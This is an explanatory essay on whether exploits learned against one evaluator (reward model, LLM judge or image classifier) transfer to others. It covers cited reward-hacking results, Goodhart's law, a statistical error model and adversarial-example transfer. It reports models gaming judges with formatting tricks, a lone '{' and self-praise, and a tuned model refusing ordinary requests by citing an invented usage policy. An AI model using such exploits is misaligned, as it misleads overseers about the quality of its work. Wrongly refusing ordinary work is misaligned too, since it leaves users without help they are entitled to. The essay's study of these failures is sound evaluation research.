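# Whether Outputs Tuned to Fool One Evaluator Also Fool Others

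## Evaluators, exploits and the meaning of transfer

Developers of AI language models often improve a model by scoring its outputs and training it to produce more of what scores well. The score comes from an evaluator, which may be a person or another model standing in for one. Every evaluator makes mistakes, and a model trained hard enough to score well will learn to produce some outputs that score well only because of those mistakes. Transfer occurs when such outputs also fool an evaluator that was not used in the training.

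In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to answer medical questions. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, graded each answer against a checklist, and its grade served as the reward. Every 20 training steps, the team had two models grade Qwen's answers to a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts. One was GPT-4o-mini, and the other was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company that costs 20 times as much to run and had no role in training. Both scores rose for about 240 steps. Claude's score then peaked at 31.2% and was lower when training ended 360 steps later, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%.

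The usual check on a tuned model is to score it with a second evaluator that was not used in training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a large judge that runs only at evaluation time, to keep its verdict independent of the training reward. *PersonalPlan* (2026), which presents a system for planning programming lessons, uses three judges that were kept out of the reward and accepted only once they agreed well enough with two human annotators. This check catches an exploit only if the exploit fails on the second evaluator. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on one judge's scores. The model ended up refusing ordinary requests, citing an invented usage policy and praising its own refusal. Scores from GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, still placed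 it near the top of a creative-writing benchmark.

### Evaluators, and two ways of optimizing against them

The three kinds of evaluator are human raters, reward models and judges. Human raters score outputs or pick the better of two. They are slow and expensive, so developers usually collect a batch of their comparisons and train a reward model on it, which gives any output a single number predicting what the raters would have preferred. A judge is a general language model instructed to score or compare outputs, often against written criteria. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats reward models and judges as lossy compressions of what developers want. In its account, a reward model picks up whatever reliably pleased the raters, such as an authoritative tone, and a judge has blind spots of its own.

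The source evaluator is the one whose verdicts were used to train or select the outputs. A second evaluator is one whose verdicts were not used for either purpose.

Reinforcement learning is the more common way to optimize against a source evaluator. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes how a grader scores every response and the algorithm shifts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This process can reinforce an exploit only if the model already produces it occasionally and the evaluator rewards it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) seeded 14 tricks into a small model at known doses. Before training began, they multiplied how often the model produced each trick by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model came to exploit its judge, the trick with the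 highest product took hold first. The trick the judge accepted most often took hold first in only 6 of them. A list of a judge's weaknesses is therefore not enough to predict which exploits tuned outputs will carry to the next evaluator.

Best-of-N selection samples N outputs, scores them all and keeps the top one. It can do harm even though it does not change the model. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model write 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems and judge them itself. The judge's pass rate for the chosen solutions exceeded their real pass rate on hidden tests by 0.20 with one sample and by 0.588 with sixteen. The real pass rate rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

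The standard measurements of what happens as this pressure grows come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large "gold" reward model played the part of the humans and labelled comparisons, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the team then optimized outputs against the small ones. Under best-of-N the gold score followed the curve

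d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected outputs have moved from the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-N that divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so N = 16 gives about 1.8 and N = 60,000 gives about 10. The gold score rises, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. Reinforcement learning produced a rise and fall too, with a slightly different formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since tied the useful amount of pressure to the amount of data. The achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Pressure beyond that buys nothing more and risks a decline.

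Gao's gold model stands in for the truth. It does not count as a second evaluator here, because its labels trained the reward models that the outputs were optimized against. The "gold-standard" judge in the experiment by Liu and colleagues has the same role, because its annotations trained the source judge. The second evaluator in that experiment is GPT-4.1, which did not supply those annotations.

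### Exploits, false positives and ground truth

An exploit is a feature of an output that raises an evaluator's score without making the output better. It can be as simple as a lone "{" in place of an answer, which R1-Distill-Verifier, one of the judges that Lyu and colleagues audited, accepts on 63% of maths problems. The model that judge was fine-tuned from accepts the bracket on 13%, and another judge, xVerify, almost never does. Whether a feature is an exploit therefore depends on the evaluator, which is why it makes sense to ask whether exploits transfer.

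The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts as right. It differs from the pass rate, the share of all outputs accepted, which is the figure people usually report. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, connect the two:

pass rate = accuracy × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (false-positive rate)

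A judge that accepts every answer gives a 100% pass rate whatever the accuracy, and less extreme judges can be almost as misleading. In Zhou's main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model answered grade-school maths problems with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and judged its own answers. Before any tuning, it was right 20.9% of the time, and as a judge it accepted 96.4% of right answers and 65.1% of wrong ones. It therefore accepted 71.6% of its answers overall (0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651), and over two thirds of the answers it accepted were wrong.

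Computing a false-positive rate requires a ground-truth check to identify which outputs are wrong. Such a check is a test of correctness that doesn't depend on any evaluator's opinion, such as an exact match with a known answer or hidden unit tests. These checks can also be wrong. The rule-based checker that Lyu and colleagues hid from their model agreed with a hand audit on 195 of 200 responses, and the other five were correct answers in the wrong format.

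No such check exists for medical advice or essays, so researchers use better evaluators instead. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models against one judge and checked them with a panel of three judges from different companies, which they call a stronger reference, not ground truth. They counted a newly won point as exploitation only if all three panel members rejected it. The count is therefore a lower bound, and it leaves out the interesting cases for studying transfer, the exploits that also fool at least one panel member.

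An exploit found against the source evaluator transfers if it also raises the second evaluator's score.

### What looks like transfer and is not

Real improvement raises both scores too. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as true quality plus a bias term plus noise. True quality appears in every judge's score, so two scores that rise together may reflect better outputs, a bias the judges share, or some of each. Yang and colleagues saw the second judge's curve bend downwards while the training score rose, which is easier to interpret. A fixed bias in the second judge would only shift its curve up or down by a constant, though they concede that a judge whose errors change along with the model could bend it. Divergence is therefore decent evidence of an exploit that did not transfer,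 but interpreting agreement requires a separate measure of true quality. In Zhou's experiment, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938 while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202, which rules out improvement. A control run that rewarded exact matches instead of the judge's approval raised accuracy slightly and produced no such inflation.

A second evaluator may also have been lenient from the start. If it would have accepted the untuned model's errors as well as the tuned model's, nothing has transferred. Leniency is common. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 models to judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback, a false-positive rate above 75% on outputs that nobody had tuned against them. *OSReward* (2026) reports that judges of computer-use agents make three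 wrongful acceptances for every wrongful rejection. Lyu and colleagues account for leniency by subtracting what the judge already wrongly accepted before training, so that only the increase counts as exploitation.

The third look-alike is a new set of questions with the same judge. This changes the test but not the evaluator, though it can seem independent because the model has never seen the questions. Su (2026) ran into this by accident in *When the Judge Gets Played*. Partway through training on one question set with GPT-4o as the judge, a model's score on a different set, SimpleQA, also graded by GPT-4o, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. In a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. The model had started writing headers, bullet points and "Key context" sections. When Su had the untrained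 model's answers reformatted in a similar style, without changing their content, GPT-4o's score for them rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The exploit generalized to new questions, but this result doesn't show whether it would work on another judge.

Su's "phantom rate" of 85% is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that were accepted, is about 29% when calculated from the same figures, up from under 1% for the untrained model.

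### The transfer ratio

Transfer comes in degrees. The transfer ratio measures it as the rise in the second evaluator's false-positive rate divided by the rise in the source evaluator's. Suppose that, of 100 wrong answers, the source evaluator accepts 30 before tuning and 70 after, while the second evaluator accepts 20 before and 40 after. The source's rate rises by 40 percentage points and the second evaluator's by 20, so the ratio is 0.5. The other rows below, also invented, show cases where the ratio needs careful interpretation.

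| Case | Source accepts, before → after | Second evaluator accepts, before → after | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 30 → 70 | 20 → 40 | 0.5 |
| Second evaluator lenient from the start | 30 → 70 | 40 → 40 | 0 |
| Second evaluator near its ceiling | 30 → 70 | 95 → 99 | 0.1 |
| Source near its ceiling | 92 → 96 | 20 → 40 | 5 |

The top two rows have identical figures after tuning, but the second evaluator's errors doubled in one and did not change in the other. Anyone who measured only the tuned outputs would miss this difference.

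Leaving out the ground-truth check is just as serious an error. Suppose tuning raises accuracy from 40% to 70%, both evaluators accept every right answer, and false-positive rates stay at 30% for the source evaluator and 20% for the second. The source's pass rate rises from 58% to 79% and the second evaluator's from 52% to 76%. Dividing the second evaluator's rise by the source's gives 1.14, which looks like complete transfer even though there was no exploit. Even with the check, the wrong answers after tuning differ from those before. If training removed the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones would be harder to spot, and false-positive rates would rise without an exploit. This is less of a concern when the number of wrong answers barely changes, as in Zhou's study.

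The ratio means little when either evaluator's acceptance rate starts near 100%. If the source's rate rises by 40 points and a second evaluator's rises from 95% to 99%, the ratio is 0.1, which suggests robustness even though the second evaluator accepts practically every exploit. The judges that Jain and colleagues tested had false-positive rates above 75%, so their rates could rise by less than 25 points, and their ratio against the same source would stay below 0.63. If the source's own rate starts near 100%, its rise is tiny, and dividing by it inflates the ratio. Any report of the ratio should include the four underlying rates.

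The ratio is also an average, so a value of 0.5 could mean that every exploit works about half as well on the second evaluator, or that half of the exploits work fully and the rest not at all. Which of these is true depends on how much of the source evaluator's error other evaluators share.

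## How much of an error a second evaluator should share

Suppose a developer samples 16 answers to a question and shows evaluator 2 the one that evaluator 1 scores highest. Evaluator 2 is likely to rate the answer highly if it is good or if it contains a mistake that most evaluators miss, but not if it scored well only because of a quirk of evaluator 1. A simple statistical model quantifies these possibilities.

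### Splitting a score into quality and error

Write evaluator i's score for an output as

S_i = Q + C + U_i

Q is the output's true quality, C is the error that evaluators share, and U_i is the error specific to evaluator i. If both evaluators overrate long answers, that error is part of C, and if only evaluator 1 overrates bullet points, that error is part of U₁. The simplest version assumes that all the terms are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, so a score measures how far an output is above or below the average one.

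How much of the source evaluator's error a second evaluator shares depends on which evaluator is second. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a theory of hiring panels, peer review and model judges, splits an evaluator's error into four parts: a bias common to all evaluators, a bias common to those trained alike, a lasting bias of its own, and noise that changes with each judgment. A second evaluator from the source's model family shares the first two biases, while an unrelated one may share only the first. Asking the source evaluator again removes only the noise.

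Let V be the variance of a score, Var(Q) + Var(C) + Var(U). When independent normal quantities add up to an unusually high total, each contributes on average in proportion to its variance. An output that scores s on evaluator 1 therefore has an expected quality of

s × Var(Q) / V

and the same rule gives its expected shared and private errors. Evaluator 2's private error played no part in the choice, so it still averages zero. Evaluator 2's expected score is

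s × (Var(Q) + Var(C)) / V

Gao and colleagues use the quality formula to explain part of what they saw in reward models, describing optimization power as divided between quality and noise. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this form regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its error. They consider it unavoidable because no measure is exact.

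Suppose the variances are 1 for quality, 0.5 for shared error and 0.5 for private error. A score then has variance V = 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The best of 16 normal draws is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so evaluator 1 records a gain of about 2.50. Only half of that gain, 1.25, is real, but evaluator 2 records 1.87, or about three quarters of it.

The table repeats the calculation with the same total error, all of it private in one row and all of it shared in another.

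| Case | Var(C) | Var(U) | Evaluator 1's gain | Evaluator 2's gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All error private | 0 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Half the error shared | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| All error shared | 1 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

With no shared error, evaluator 2 does not overstate quality. If all the error is shared, it gives the same scores as evaluator 1 and adds no information. When both shared and private error are present, evaluator 2's overstatement divided by evaluator 1's is Var(C) / (Var(C) + Var(U)), which is 0.5 in the middle row. This ratio is the score-based counterpart of the transfer ratio, which counts wrongful acceptances. Sampling more answers makes every gain larger but does not change the ratio of overstatements.

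### Why agreement between two evaluators cannot settle the matter

Evaluator 1's overstatement is an example of an effect that *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes in business decisions. Estimates can be right on average across all the options and still be too high, on average, for whichever option looks best. Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking the estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of the theoretical problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat because the same kind of correction works ("just use Bayes!").

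Shrinking requires knowing how much of the variance in scores comes from quality, though, and that can't be determined from two evaluators' scores alone. In the worked example, each evaluator's scores have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1.5. An analyst who assumes that evaluators share no errors will treat 1.5 as the variance of quality. Shrinking the average of the winner's two scores then gives an estimate of 1.87, the same as evaluator 2's figure. An analyst who knows that quality has a variance of 1 gets 1.25 from the same two scores. The scores are consistent with both variances, so finding out which is right requires a ground-truth check on at least some of the outputs.

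Correlations between real models' scores are ambiguous in the same way. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 language models scored the same responses, and the correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.609 over the 66 pairs. If those scores followed the additive model with equal variances, a gain in one judge's score would come with a gain about 61% as large in a second judge's score. That shared gain could be entirely real quality, or it could be mostly error that both judges share.

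A correlation across many prompts can also be the wrong measure, because best-of-N selection depends on whether an evaluator can tell apart answers to a single prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four candidates of true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that gives all four the same score must choose at random, so the average quality of its choice is about 0.74. Its scores may still correlate well with quality across the dataset because it can tell easy prompts from hard ones. For the same reason, two judges could agree across prompts but share few errors within them, or the reverse.

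### The case for trusting a second opinion

People who check tuned outputs with a second evaluator rarely spell out why they expect it to catch an exploit. The reasoning seems to be:

1. The second evaluator makes different errors from the source.
2. The optimizer never used the second evaluator's verdicts.
3. The second evaluator is able to see the flaw.
4. So it will mark down outputs that owe their scores to the source's errors.

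*Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) analysed 239,521 quality ratings that 12,649 experts gave to published papers. Differences between the experts explained 61% of the variance, and differences between papers and journals explained only 7%. An error that every expert made about a paper would mostly count as a difference between papers, so shared errors seem to explain little of the variance. But part of the 61% comes from differences in severity, which don't protect against an exploit, because a rater who marks everything down by the same amount ranks outputs just as a lenient one does.

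The conclusion also requires more than some difference between the evaluators' errors. Evaluator 2 gives the right answer only if C is close to zero. In the middle row of the table, half of the error variance is private, but a third of the gain that evaluator 2 reports is still false. There are particular reasons to expect model evaluators to share more error than that condition allows. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that developers often fine-tune the reward models in an ensemble from one base model, which may correlate their errors, and that combining the models removes independent errors but not shared ones. In Arbuzov's formula, averaging also leaves the shared error in place, so a large panel may amount to only a few independent votes.

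Keeping evaluator 2 away from the optimizer holds evaluator 2's private error at zero on average among the selected outputs. It has no effect on C, because selection on evaluator 1 raises the shared error whether or not anyone consults evaluator 2.

Even this limited protection is easy to lose. Suppose the developer trains on evaluator 1, saves copies of the model (checkpoints) during training, and releases the one that evaluator 2 scores highest. Evaluator 2 is then a source evaluator because its scores selected the outputs, even though it never supplied a training reward. The chosen checkpoint will tend to be one that evaluator 2 happens to overrate.

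An evaluator overrates the winner more when the candidates are closer in quality. With three equally good options and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to the simulation in their original paper, put the figure at 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they lie two apart. Late checkpoints from a single run are often close in quality, which puts them near the high end of that range. But they may also share errors, and an error that raises every checkpoint's score equally doesn't affect which one is chosen. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the overstatement for candidates that share part of their error, and only the part that differs between candidates inflates the winner on a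 fresh test set.

They also measured the effect of reusing a test set. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions over many rounds, and the loop kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small, fixed set of questions. In the loops that accepted any apparent improvement, the final score on a set of 16 questions exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used removed the average bias in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The loops overfitted to a set of questions, and a developer who chooses checkpoints with evaluator 2 can overfit to that evaluator in the same way. Fresh questions will not fix that, because evaluator 2 would have the same biases when scoring them, so the final measurement needs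 a third evaluator or a ground-truth check.

Using evaluator 2 in this way does improve the selection. If the developer in the worked example picks the best of 16 answers by the average of both scores, quality rises by 1.34 instead of 1.25. However, each evaluator's score now rises by 2.34, and neither evaluator can still serve as a check on the other. The score from a third evaluator with the same shared error would rise by 2.00.

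A capable enough model that has read a great deal about what reviewers reward could, without seeing any verdicts, favour errors that it expects any reviewer to accept. In the additive model, this would increase C directly. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term adversarial Goodhart for cases where another agent, with goals of its own, acts on its knowledge of the measure. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture this, since the GPT-3 models they used in 2022 were too weak for such strategies, and they warned that their scaling laws may break down for models capable of them.

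The additive model assumes that both evaluators see Q fully, which is generous. Suppose neither evaluator can tell whether a citation is real. Both will give a made-up citation the same credit as a real one, and that shared mistake belongs in C. Two evaluators can therefore share an error because neither can see a flaw, even if they have no tastes in common. This kind of error is also hard to notice from ordinary outputs, because if nearly all the citations are real, evaluators who check them and evaluators who don't will give similar scores.

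In one of the controlled experiments by Wang and colleagues, an evaluator may have missed the damage done by training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow instructions and gave it a bonus reward for praising its own answers. Its score on IFBench, a benchmark of instruction following, fell from 31.7 to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers, it scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 before training and 8.5 for a model trained without the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favored habits the model picked up in training. The evidence is thin because the two benchmarks set different tasks and the model's score did fall on a third benchmark, which tests writing.

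### Where the model breaks down

In the additive model, quality and evaluator 2's score always rise with evaluator 1's score, but more slowly. Experiments contradict this. The gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiment rose and then fell, as did the second judge's score in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise violates the model's assumptions or another form of Goodhart's law is involved. They attribute most of the decline to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves outputs into a region where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds. For example, a reward model may learn from its training data that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

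The additive model describes choosing among outputs that a model already produces. Training can make outputs that it almost never produced before. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the danger with the story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. The bounty made people change something that the authorities had taken as fixed. To represent this, add a term to each score:

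S_i = Q + C + U_i + b_i × Y

Y is a feature that is zero in almost all ordinary outputs, and b_i is how much evaluator i rewards it. While Y is zero, it does not affect the variance of either evaluator's scores or the correlation between them, so b₁ and b₂ cannot be estimated from ordinary outputs. If training then increases Y, evaluator 1's score rises by b₁Y and evaluator 2's by b₂Y. The ratio b₂/b₁ measures how much of the exploit transfers, and it can be 0, 1 or more than 1, however well the two evaluators agreed beforehand. The lone "{" that fooled some maths judges and not others is such a feature, because it almost never occurs as an ordinary answer. Agreement on ordinary outputs is therefore a poor guide to transfer in principle, and it did not predict transfer in experiments that compared the two.

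Evaluators can disagree about outputs tuned to score well, or they can make the same errors. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues compared reward models that performed similarly on ordinary outputs. The reward models gave very different rewards once the team optimized against them, and tuning a model against one did not improve its score on another trained on the same data. The errors specific to each reward model had evidently grown. But the team also found exploits that still worked against several reward models combined, because they all made similar errors.

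Rare, extreme errors make the proportional rule inaccurate even without any new kind of output. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and evaluator 1's only error is a trick, present in 1% of outputs at random, that adds 10 points to the score. The trick's variance is about 1, so the rule predicts that half of any gain is real. With 16 samples, the trick usually doesn't appear, and quality rises by about 1.5. With 200 samples, at least one output will probably contain the trick and be selected, and the quality gain falls to about 0.8. Evaluator 2 reports a gain of about 0.8 if it is immune to the trick and about 9.5 if it isn't.

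Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that selecting for very high scores can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of selected outputs falls back to the average of unselected outputs as the required score rises, because an enormous score is then almost always due to one enormous error. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, expected quality instead grows without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail determines whether over-optimizing is merely useless or harmful.

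With heavy tails, a second evaluator's scores reflect either almost all of the gain from extreme selection or almost none of it. If U₁ has the heaviest tail, the winners score highly because of evaluator 1's private error, and evaluator 2 gives them ordinary scores. If C has the heaviest tail, evaluator 2's scores show almost the whole gain, even though almost none of it is real. The shares of variance in the worked example no longer matter.

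It is uncertain how often reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to random text and to text from a Llama model, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. When they searched for inputs with extreme scores, they found only modest scores. They therefore suspect that a dependence between error and quality, instead of heavy tails, caused the decline Gao and colleagues measured. Such dependence can make selection fail even when every error is light-tailed and averages zero at each level of quality. In their counterexample, only outputs of middling quality receive noisy scores, so the very highest scores go to middling outputs and hard selection does not improve quality.

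Independence is probably the least realistic of the model's assumptions. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post with the same heavy-tail result, objected that the usual worry about Goodhart's law is that a measure behaves differently outside its ordinary domain. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) has since given a formal treatment that doesn't assume independence.

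Wang and colleagues added one known bias at a time to a judge's reward in eight settings, and the model learned to exploit it in six. The time this took varied with how often the rewarded habit had accompanied good answers early in training. Particular words and phrases of blessing were about as common in successful answers as in failed ones, and the model was exploiting them by step 116 at the latest. Self-praise was more common in failed answers, and the model took at least 460 steps to exploit it. Six runs are not many, but the pattern makes sense, because training that rewards good answers also reinforces whatever features come with them. Several evaluators would probably learn to treat the same features as signs of quality. If so, the errors that training finds soonest are more likely than most to be shared.

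## Adversarial images: what carries over between networks and to people

Computer vision researchers have been measuring shared errors since 2013, using image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to a category such as "dog" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a model get it wrong. The network the attacker uses to compute the alteration is the source evaluator, and any other network or person shown the picture is a second evaluator.

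### From one network to the next

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture's pixels that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. They found such a change for every picture they tried. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a range of ordinary photographs "ostrich" after changes that were hard to see.

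The team tested whether the same altered image would fool networks trained separately. Each network starts from random weights, so networks from different training runs would be expected to be fooled by different changes. The team split a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained small networks on each. They then altered test digits to fool one network and tested the others on them.

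| Network | Error on unaltered digits | Error after the smallest change that fools the source | Error after an enlarged change | Error after random noise as large as the enlarged change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source network | 2.0% | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Different layer sizes, same half of the data | 2.1% | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same design, other half of the data | 2.1% | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

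Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. Calculated from error rates instead of false-positive rates, the transfer ratio for the network trained on the other half of the data is 0.04 for the smallest changes and 0.42 for the enlarged ones. The ratio therefore depends on the size of the change as well as on the two evaluators. A change just large enough to fool the source network often fails to fool another.

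Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in extremely rare pockets scattered densely among ordinary pictures, as the rational numbers are among the reals. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that this does not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If each network had its own random pockets, we would not expect different networks to fail on the same pictures, let alone give the same wrong answer.

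Their own explanation starts from a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by

ε × m × n

where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. With 1,000 pixels and a change of 0.01 to each, the effect is as large as changing ten typical pixels from black to white. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for this to work. Their attack computes the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the network's error, and takes one step in the direction that increases the error.

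On this account, exploits transfer because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by altering images of digits to fool a deep network, then testing two simpler models on them. When the deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, a less linear model that responds strongly only to inputs close to patterns it has learned. Both are far above the one in nine expected if every wrong digit were equally likely. The radial basis function network was also rarely confident in its mistakes.

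They also combined twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds, to see whether individual quirks would average out. Images altered to fool only one of the networks still gave the combination an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for images altered to fool all twelve. In the additive model, this means almost all of the error was shared.

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) extended the tests to methods that have little in common with neural networks. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the digits altered to fool a logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. A neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which kind of model the alterations were aimed at. Some of that range arose because the alterations aimed at the decision tree were about a tenth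 as large as the rest. A majority vote of five different kinds of model still misclassified up to 44.14% of the altered digits.

The same team then attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing how they worked. They had each service label 800 inputs, trained a logistic regression on the labels, and altered pictures to fool that regression. Amazon's classifier mislabeled 96.19% of the altered pictures and Google's mislabeled 88.94%. Each service's labels had trained the regression used against it, however, so neither was a second evaluator in the strict sense.

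### Overlapping directions of vulnerability

One explanation of transfer is geometric. A picture with 784 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and altering the picture moves the point in some direction. A network's decision boundary is the surface where its answer changes. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how many independent directions lead across that surface and how many of them also fool a second network.

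There can be many such directions, because an attack doesn't have to follow the gradient exactly. Tramèr and colleagues prove that if a step needs only a fraction α of the gradient's full effect, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can achieve it. At α = 0.15, that is 44 directions. For two simple digit classifiers, they found an average of 44.28 directions that fooled the source network, and 24.87 of these also fooled the other. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the other network 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, the type then standard for images, they found an average of 15.18 directions that fooled the source, and only 2.24 of these also fooled the other.

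They also measured how far apart the boundaries of different models lie. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from a picture to the nearest boundary. An alteration that goes a little past the first boundary will therefore usually cross the second, which explains why Szegedy's enlarged changes transferred so much better. Adversarial training, in which a network is trained on altered pictures, widened the average gap from 0.32 to 0.63 units, which was not enough to prevent this. An attacker had to move a picture 1.64 units to cross the undefended network's boundary and so about 2.27 to cross both, and the attack in the experiment moved pictures by 5.

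This account predicts that two evaluators share exploits when their boundaries lie close together in the directions that an attacker uses. Similar accuracy does not guarantee this, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with an artificial example. A linear and a quadratic model could each tell 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy, and more than 60% of alterations transferred between them. The team then marked two central pixels in every training image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and matching signs in 7s. A linear model cannot use this clue, which depends on the product of the two pixels, but the quadratic model came to rely on it. Small changes could still fool each model, but the changes that fooled one did not fool the other. Applying both changes at once fooled both models, so even two evaluators with no errors in common do not protect against someone who optimizes against both.

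### Features that people do not use

Geometry doesn't explain why separately trained networks put their boundaries in similar places. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute the similarity to the photographs, which they say contain faint patterns that help predict the category but that people don't notice or use. A network trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps, and an attacker can reverse a faint pattern with a tiny change to the image.

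"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" calls a feature f useful for separating two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, if y × f(x) is positive on average over pictures x. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst small change to each picture, and non-robust if it does not. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds.

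To test whether non-robust features are real information, the team trained networks on pictures that looked mislabeled:

1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and choose another category, say "cat".
2. Alter the picture slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. To a person it still looks like a dog.
3. Label the altered picture "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
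4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels.
5. Test it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

When each altered picture was labeled with a new category chosen at random, the new network scored 63.3% on real photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. In a harsher version, every category had a fixed wrong partner, so that all the dogs might be labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible animal would then get real photographs systematically wrong, yet accuracy was still 43.7%. The faint patterns in the alterations must therefore have predicted the real categories, rather than being meaningless quirks of the first network.

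Under this explanation, two evaluators will share exploits if they have learned the same non-robust features, which is likely when they learned from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on pictures altered to fool one network. The designs that classified ordinary photographs best after this training were also the ones most often fooled by the original network's adversarial examples. A network's design therefore affects how often it shares exploits with another network, even when the data are the same.

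It also predicts that people will mostly be immune, since they do not use non-robust features, and that a network restricted to robust features will share more of its weaknesses with people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) qualifies the first prediction. It proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of things people do recognize, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. If so, alterations should affect people somewhat, though less than they affect networks.

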